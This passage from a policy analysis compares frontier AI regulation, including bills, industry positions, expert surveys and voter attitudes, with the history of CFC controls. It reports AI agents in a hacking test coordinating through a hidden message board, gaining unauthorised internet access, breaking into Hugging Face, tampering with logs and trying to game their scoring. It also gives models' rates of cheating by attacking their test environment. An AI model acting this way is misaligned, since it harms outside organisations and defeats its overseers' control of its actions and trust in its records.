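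Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious alternative, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most developers are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, whereas Scientist AI would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. Scientist AI could suggest hypotheses to researchers. It could also estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, so that a safety system could block dangerous actions.

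This design would keep much of AI's value for research but lose the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, which is a large part of what customers now want. The 2025 paper was a research plan, so it offers little evidence about how such a system would perform at the frontier. Users could also turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. A rule would therefore have to control how people used the system as well as how developers built it.

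The third candidate is already in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them gradually to people defending computer systems. Most customers therefore get most of the benefit, though the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced for training and testing uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

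The evidence that these safeguards work comes largely from OpenAI. When it tested the models with requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

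These safeguards resemble the containment rules for recombinant DNA. But biologists weakened the bacteria they used, whereas AI developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. Later that month, the company shelved the next version because it did not do so reliably. Limits on customers also do not prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing, when the July incidents occurred.

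### Whether anything can replace generality

Many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at every intellectual task. On this view, generality is the product, and nothing narrower can replace it. A customer can use one model both to write code and to analyse contracts, and the developer spreads the cost of training over millions of such uses. A substitute is also hard to specify because nobody has yet discovered the most valuable uses of these systems, whereas replacements for CFCs only had to do known jobs such as cooling refrigerators or cleaning circuit boards.

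The reply is that substitutes look impossible partly because nobody has needed them. Research on CFC replacements, for instance, grew rapidly only after the Montreal Protocol. Few investors will fund a less autonomous AI while rivals can sell agents without restriction, but a binding limit would give them a reason to. The pauses offer some support for this, since both companies decided that training could not continue without new systems to detect escape attempts, and built them within weeks. But these systems made the existing type of product safer rather than producing a substitute. The chemical industry also had a head start in 1987, while Scientist AI has not yet proved competitive at the frontier.

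A law that capped only the computing used in training could also encourage the wrong kind of innovation. Developers would look for algorithms that achieved more with less computing, and dangerous models would become cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms for this reason, which makes the agreement they propose more intrusive and harder to verify. A rule that required evidence of safe behaviour before a model could act without supervision would reward safer designs more directly, but it would depend on tests that developers admit are still unreliable.

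## Frontier AI: developers that ask to be regulated

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for binding federal rules on frontier AI. OpenAI supports parts of a bill before the House of Representatives, and Anthropic has drafted its own. This counts as industry acceptance of audits and incident reports under the test in the first section. It is much less clear that the industry would accept a legal limit on how capable its models become or how quickly they improve.

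### Two bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier before. The thresholds below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
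| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within three years | Accept continuing assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. To meet the verifier's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by assisting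 with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. A developer that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day for each violation. Most other breaches could bring fines of $1 million a day, roughly half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue.

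On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had backed state legislation before but never a federal requirement for outside audits.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress by early November. The draft borrows language from California's recent AI laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before the governor signed it in 2025. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly.

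The two bills differ most in how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale the draft specifies. A judge would have to assess the risk of such harm before it happened, and the company's lawyers would dispute the estimate.

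### Amodei's essays and the White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive went further than audits in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. He proposed three steps:

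- outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The other two depend on rivals or governments. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

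Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave the most capable models running inside the companies, where much of the danger Amodei described would arise.

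On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it does not count as a binding rule.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop a more advanced one. The fifth would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,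 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety research. The company wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. This fits its argument that a developer that holds back loses ground when competitors carry on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay training its next model.

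### What the industry opposes

Technology companies have fought hardest for federal preemption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a milder version. Their draft, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Unions and consumer groups attacked the preemption clause.

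The trade group CCIA also opposes individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA speaks for many technology companies, so its lobbying does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic wants, but it does show that the rest of the industry has not followed the leading developers in accepting regulation.

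Election spending is similarly divided. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national policy over state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Brockman's donation did not come from OpenAI, but a legislator deciding how to vote on a state bill could reasonably give more weight to it than to Lehane's endorsement of federal audits.

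As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would not override stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the revision. The current Congress ends in January, so any version will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

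The revision helps test the industry's support, because a company that backed federal audits mainly to escape state laws would no longer have a reason to back them. Anthropic's own draft would override some state laws, in much the same three areas as the original FRONTIER Act. Yet on 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. "Primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions, but this is still a large concession. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

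### Does any developer have something to sell?

Only regulation could create a market for DuPont's expensive replacements for CFCs. No frontier developer has a comparable product. The bills would regulate Claude and ChatGPT themselves, and an audited model does the same work as an unaudited one. Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety, and Amodei says many recruits join because of it. But if the law required every company to meet the same standards, Anthropic would stand out less.

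The companies could also gain less directly, because audits have fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small firms. A company that only just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act spends about $330 million a year on AI. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add 1.5 per cent to that spending, whereas Anthropic earns $5 million in about 40 minutes. The burden is unequal, but it would hardly deter a rival that can raise a billion dollars.

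Anthropic's thresholds would exempt more of its smaller competitors than the FRONTIER Act would. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up that trained a frontier model, with $30 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual spending, would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act but would be exempt from Anthropic's rules.

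Open-weight models give a better reason to suspect that developers who ask for regulation would gain a hidden advantage from it. Anyone can download and run these models, which makes them a cheap alternative to Claude and ChatGPT. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk report. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so an order to suspend the model would achieve little. A cautious verifier might therefore object to any release of weights, and if that objection prevented the release, companies that keep their models private would have one less competitor.

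Chinese developers are harder to audit. The bill covers any company doing business in the United States, but an American verifier would struggle to inspect records in Beijing. Some Chinese models also fall below the bill's computing threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Audits alone would therefore put American companies at a slight disadvantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants other measures against Chinese competitors, including limits on chip exports and on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Those measures would help Anthropic commercially, whatever their value for national security.

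Amodei's position on liability, however, suggests that he is not seeking regulation to protect his company. A company looking for protection would want compliance with the law to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei rejects this in a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

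The developers' strongest motive for seeking regulation, like DuPont's, is probably to bind their rivals too. Companies with this motive can give a rule real support, but only while they expect their rivals to obey it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They want barriers to new competitors and restrictions on substitutes, as when butter producers tried to suppress margarine. The economist Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays because of their moral beliefs, and bootleggers supported them because they gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists made the public case, so politicians didn't have to defend the bootleggers' profits.

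In the AI debate, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers, though Anthropic could be seen as both. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, believes that rules aimed only at the big laboratories let them write the rules and keep others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the terms. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative site Hot Air, goes further and alleges that the outside auditors would come from organisations that Anthropic, its investors and their associates control.

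Le Pogam's charge does not fit the bills well, because their thresholds exempt most small companies and the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on the largest. A waiting period like Anthropic's, which covers only models that advance the frontier, would also burden the leader more than the companies catching up. The worry about auditors is more serious, even without Hot Air's accusations, because few people outside the laboratories know how to evaluate a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on that independence every year.

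Self-interested support can still produce a good rule. DuPont stood to profit from the limits on CFCs, and the limits protected the ozone layer anyway. It makes sense to look for clauses in Anthropic's draft that serve the company better than the public. Two candidates are the requirement for a court order and the ban on action by other agencies. Amodei's November essay seems to soften the draft's position, since, according to Hot Air's summary, it would let the government block a model through an administrative process. It would be better evidence of a change if Anthropic's lobbyists asked Congress to replace the court order in the draft, because an essay commits the company to little.

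### Support for limits on capability

An audit lets the government see what a company is doing, but a company that passes can keep building more powerful models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified capability level. By that definition, the accord does not pace AI development, and the FRONTIER Act would do so only during an emergency.

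Even audits may achieve less than intended. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it actually uses. Evaluators embedded in a company might notice such a discrepancy. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from the evaluation group METR have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. But thezvi thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

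Amodei's waiting period and the proposal that models meet safety thresholds before companies advance further would both be real limits on development. But both are only outlined in an essay, and Baker Botts mentions neither in its account of Anthropic's draft bill. Altman has endorsed pacing in principle, which is not the same as supporting a particular statutory limit. Investors seemed untroubled by the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected a law that would seriously reduce the company's growth.

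Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered to accept such a ban.

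## Frontier AI: expert agreement, incidents and voters

Governments can impose limits without an industry's consent, as American regulators did when they banned CFC sprays over DuPont's objections. Governments are more likely to try if experts agree on what to do, or if voters will punish them for doing nothing. By December 2026 many AI researchers and most American voters were worried about AI, but mostly for different reasons.

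### How worried the experts are

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024, analysed 1,580 of them and published the results in September 2026.

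In answer to one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean estimate was 18 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, double the median of a year earlier.

Only a tenth of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The survey's lead author argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at these venues. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026, so the researchers may have changed their minds since.

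Other studies give lower numbers or cover milder questions. AI specialists in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now has a regular expert panel, and Portfolio reports that the median panellist expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, though researchers who worry more about other risks, such as fraud, may still take a small chance of extinction seriously.

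A panel of 272 experts, convened by two MIT groups in late 2025, sounds more alarmed. It judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, though $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found "dispersion rather than consensus" in the panellists' top three concerns.

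### Agreement on the danger but not the remedy

A government needs to know more than that a risk is serious. The table separates that question from three others, using these surveys and a September paper on automated AI research by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Question | Evidence of agreement | Evidence of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
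| Is the risk serious? | Half the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent loss of power | Only 3 per cent in another study called existential risk their main concern |
| What would cause it? | Many insiders point to AI systems that automate AI research | The panel's most common top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27 per cent of lists |
| When? | The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys | When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098 |
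| What should governments do? | 72 per cent want more safety research | 34 per cent prefer faster progress, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower |

The two dates in the third row come from the same survey. They are 56 years apart even though the questions sound nearly equivalent, so neither is a firm basis for a deadline.

Employees of the frontier companies agreed on a modest remedy in July 2026. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

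The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories of the letter who disagree about what should happen next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Some worried insiders reject the letter's premise. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half and thinks companies could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

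Expert agreement on frontier AI is only partial under the first section's test, which requires one causal account and one recommended policy. Many experts would support audits and reporting, but they disagree about limits on development. Expert agreement on CFCs was also partial under this test, and countries still agreed a treaty, so partial agreement does not rule one out.

### What ozone scientists could measure

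The ozone experts disagreed about quantities that anyone could check, such as the amounts of ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere. The British team that found the ozone hole from Antarctica didn't need permission from DuPont or any other CFC manufacturer. AI researchers have no comparable measurement of how close a developer is to losing control of its systems.

Chan and colleagues show how much is missing. They write about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity.

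Better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. But new ideas also become harder to find. The paper uses a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe which effect wins once AI does all the research:

- if *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades;
- if *r* is exactly 1, it continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

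Estimates of *r* from three fields of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, AI companies would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The computing power researchers need to test their ideas may well be another obstacle. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion, but nobody knows whether they do. The paper also finds no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and it calls the evidence as a whole preliminary and sometimes mixed.

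AI companies hold much of the missing data. To estimate *r* properly, researchers need to know how developers divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Anthropic has published one useful indicator, the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But other companies do not have to report this figure or calculate it the same way. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports, which would be a first step towards the kind of shared evidence that ozone scientists had.

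The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Bengio and published by the British government, is the closest equivalent in AI to the scientific assessments of the ozone layer. Chan and colleagues cite it to support the point that people cannot yet rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. A review of such questions cannot include measurements that companies have not made or released.

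### The dissenters

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He has long argued that human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, and that large language models lack both. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September that he still did not consider these models a viable path to human-level intelligence. On this view, rules designed for superhuman systems are premature, and LeCun has opposed regulating AI research.

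Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, doubts the technology for a related reason. He argues that these systems are unreliable, especially on problems unlike those in their training data, and he has disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence. Yet he asked the Senate in 2023 for a new agency to oversee AI. He thinks unreliable systems in wide use are dangerous enough to regulate.

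Some evidence supports their doubts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some research tasks that experienced people can complete. In an October poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 per cent thought general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, though a poll this small proves little. But the best systems, which in 2023 could complete only tasks lasting seconds, now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days.

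LeCun and Marcus make a good case against confident predictions of superintelligence. Their arguments are less reassuring about attacks on computer systems, because these do not require human-level intelligence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

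OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The main aim was to learn how the test was scored and game it. That is less sinister than a plan to harm people, but an ordinary test was enough to produce a real attack that nobody had asked for.

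According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

The attack fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company and suggested that greater harm could follow, and the public and officials learned of OpenAI's part in it at about the same time. Like the ozone hole, it was a warning that came without injuries.

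But people can blame the attack either on a badly secured test or on developers' inability to control what their agents try to do. Better barriers, like OpenAI's move to cut its training off from the internet, would address the first problem but only delay harm from the second. The attack could lead to safer testing without limiting what developers build, much as the deaths at the lead plants led to safer factories but did not end leaded petrol.

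### What the attack changed

Congress responded quickly, but mostly with proposals. The FRONTIER Act can owe little of its content to the attack, because its authors had already made a version public in June. The clearer responses came in September:

- ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*;
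- Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported;
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incidents when they proposed to ban superintelligence.

In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say already has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to assess incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats also intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

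None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, but it is too early to conclude that the attack failed as a focusing event. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and governments took more than two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after British scientists reported the ozone hole.

### What voters objected to

On 3 November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" one. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters.

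Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, though other trackers give slightly different totals. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that more than half the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from advisory votes to outright bans.

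These results do not show how many voters had catastrophic risk in mind, because the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question. An August survey of 1,000 adults, described by Talking Points Memo, is a better guide. It found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, and it asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
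|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28 per cent |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15 per cent |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13 per cent |
| Higher utility bills | 10 per cent |

Most of the reasons people gave were therefore local. A minority cited distrust of AI, and they did not necessarily fear a catastrophe.

When YouGov asked Americans in October 2025, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

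Most likely, voters acted on local costs and were readier to do so because of a wider unease about AI. Congress can deal with those costs without regulating frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it alongside the safety bills, none of which has got as far. The local measures also do little about catastrophic risk, since a company can build data centres in another state.

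### What is already binding

American states and the European Union have adopted binding rules on frontier AI. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises the state laws.

| Place | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
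| California | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York | In force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Illinois | From 2028 | Developers must undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance |

Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. California, New York and the European Union adopted their laws before the Hugging Face attack, so a focusing event was not necessary for these first rules.

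These laws are early and binding, but they restrain developers very little. They mainly require companies to plan for risks and disclose them, and none limits how capable a model may become. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally for research or do not specify what to measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no customer had access to them.

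### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

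The sponsors have had trouble defining what they want to ban. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes models already on sale. A later version, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals it controlled, but a court applying this bill would have to decide what a model could do.

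The election has improved the prospects for AI legislation in general more than for a ban. President Trump has resisted calls for greater federal oversight and can veto any bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

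## Frontier AI: regulation under national security competition

President Trump has resisted federal oversight of American AI companies, but his administration restricts what Chinese ones can do. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department limited the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Three days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. Both positions rest on the belief that the United States has to stay ahead of China. In the historical cases, security arguments favoured restraint when leaders said it would make their own country safer. On AI, American leaders have mostly made that argument for restraints on others.

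### How security framing changes decisions

Officials can act quickly against a threat to national security. The Commerce Department's chip rule took effect three days after its release, and the public can comment until 19 January, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous model, has been before Congress since July.

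A new AI model can itself alarm rival governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, worried officials in Washington and Beijing last spring. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks with China, but in May it began exploring an emergency channel.

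Security framing also encourages secrecy, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a dispute among scholars about whether secrecy helps. Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project to argue that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. A secret AI project therefore could not count on a long head start over rivals in which to work on safety. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages deliberation inside a government and the trust needed to cooperate with other governments.

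National security competition can also keep important decisions from the public. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That figure became public only in November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records, as Lau and colleagues report. None of the chips had shipped by May, but Congress had little chance to debate the policy before officials carried it out.

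### Is there a race?

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers rarely treat threats to all of humanity as a shared security problem. He argues that when states are rivals, their governments usually put dangers to the nation ahead of dangers to humanity. Each government worries about how a joint measure would affect its position relative to its rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946 fits this argument, because the Soviet Union saw international control of atomic energy as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, but CFCs gave neither superpower a military advantage.

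*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that there is little evidence that China is making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, and that Americans who insist they are in a race could cause one. A government that expects its rival to neglect safety has a reason to do the same, which then confirms the rival's suspicions. Talk of a race also gives companies an argument against regulation.

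When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Their response gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support, since officials who thought superintelligence was close would hardly have dismissed its dangers this way. The exchange also fits Sears's argument. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

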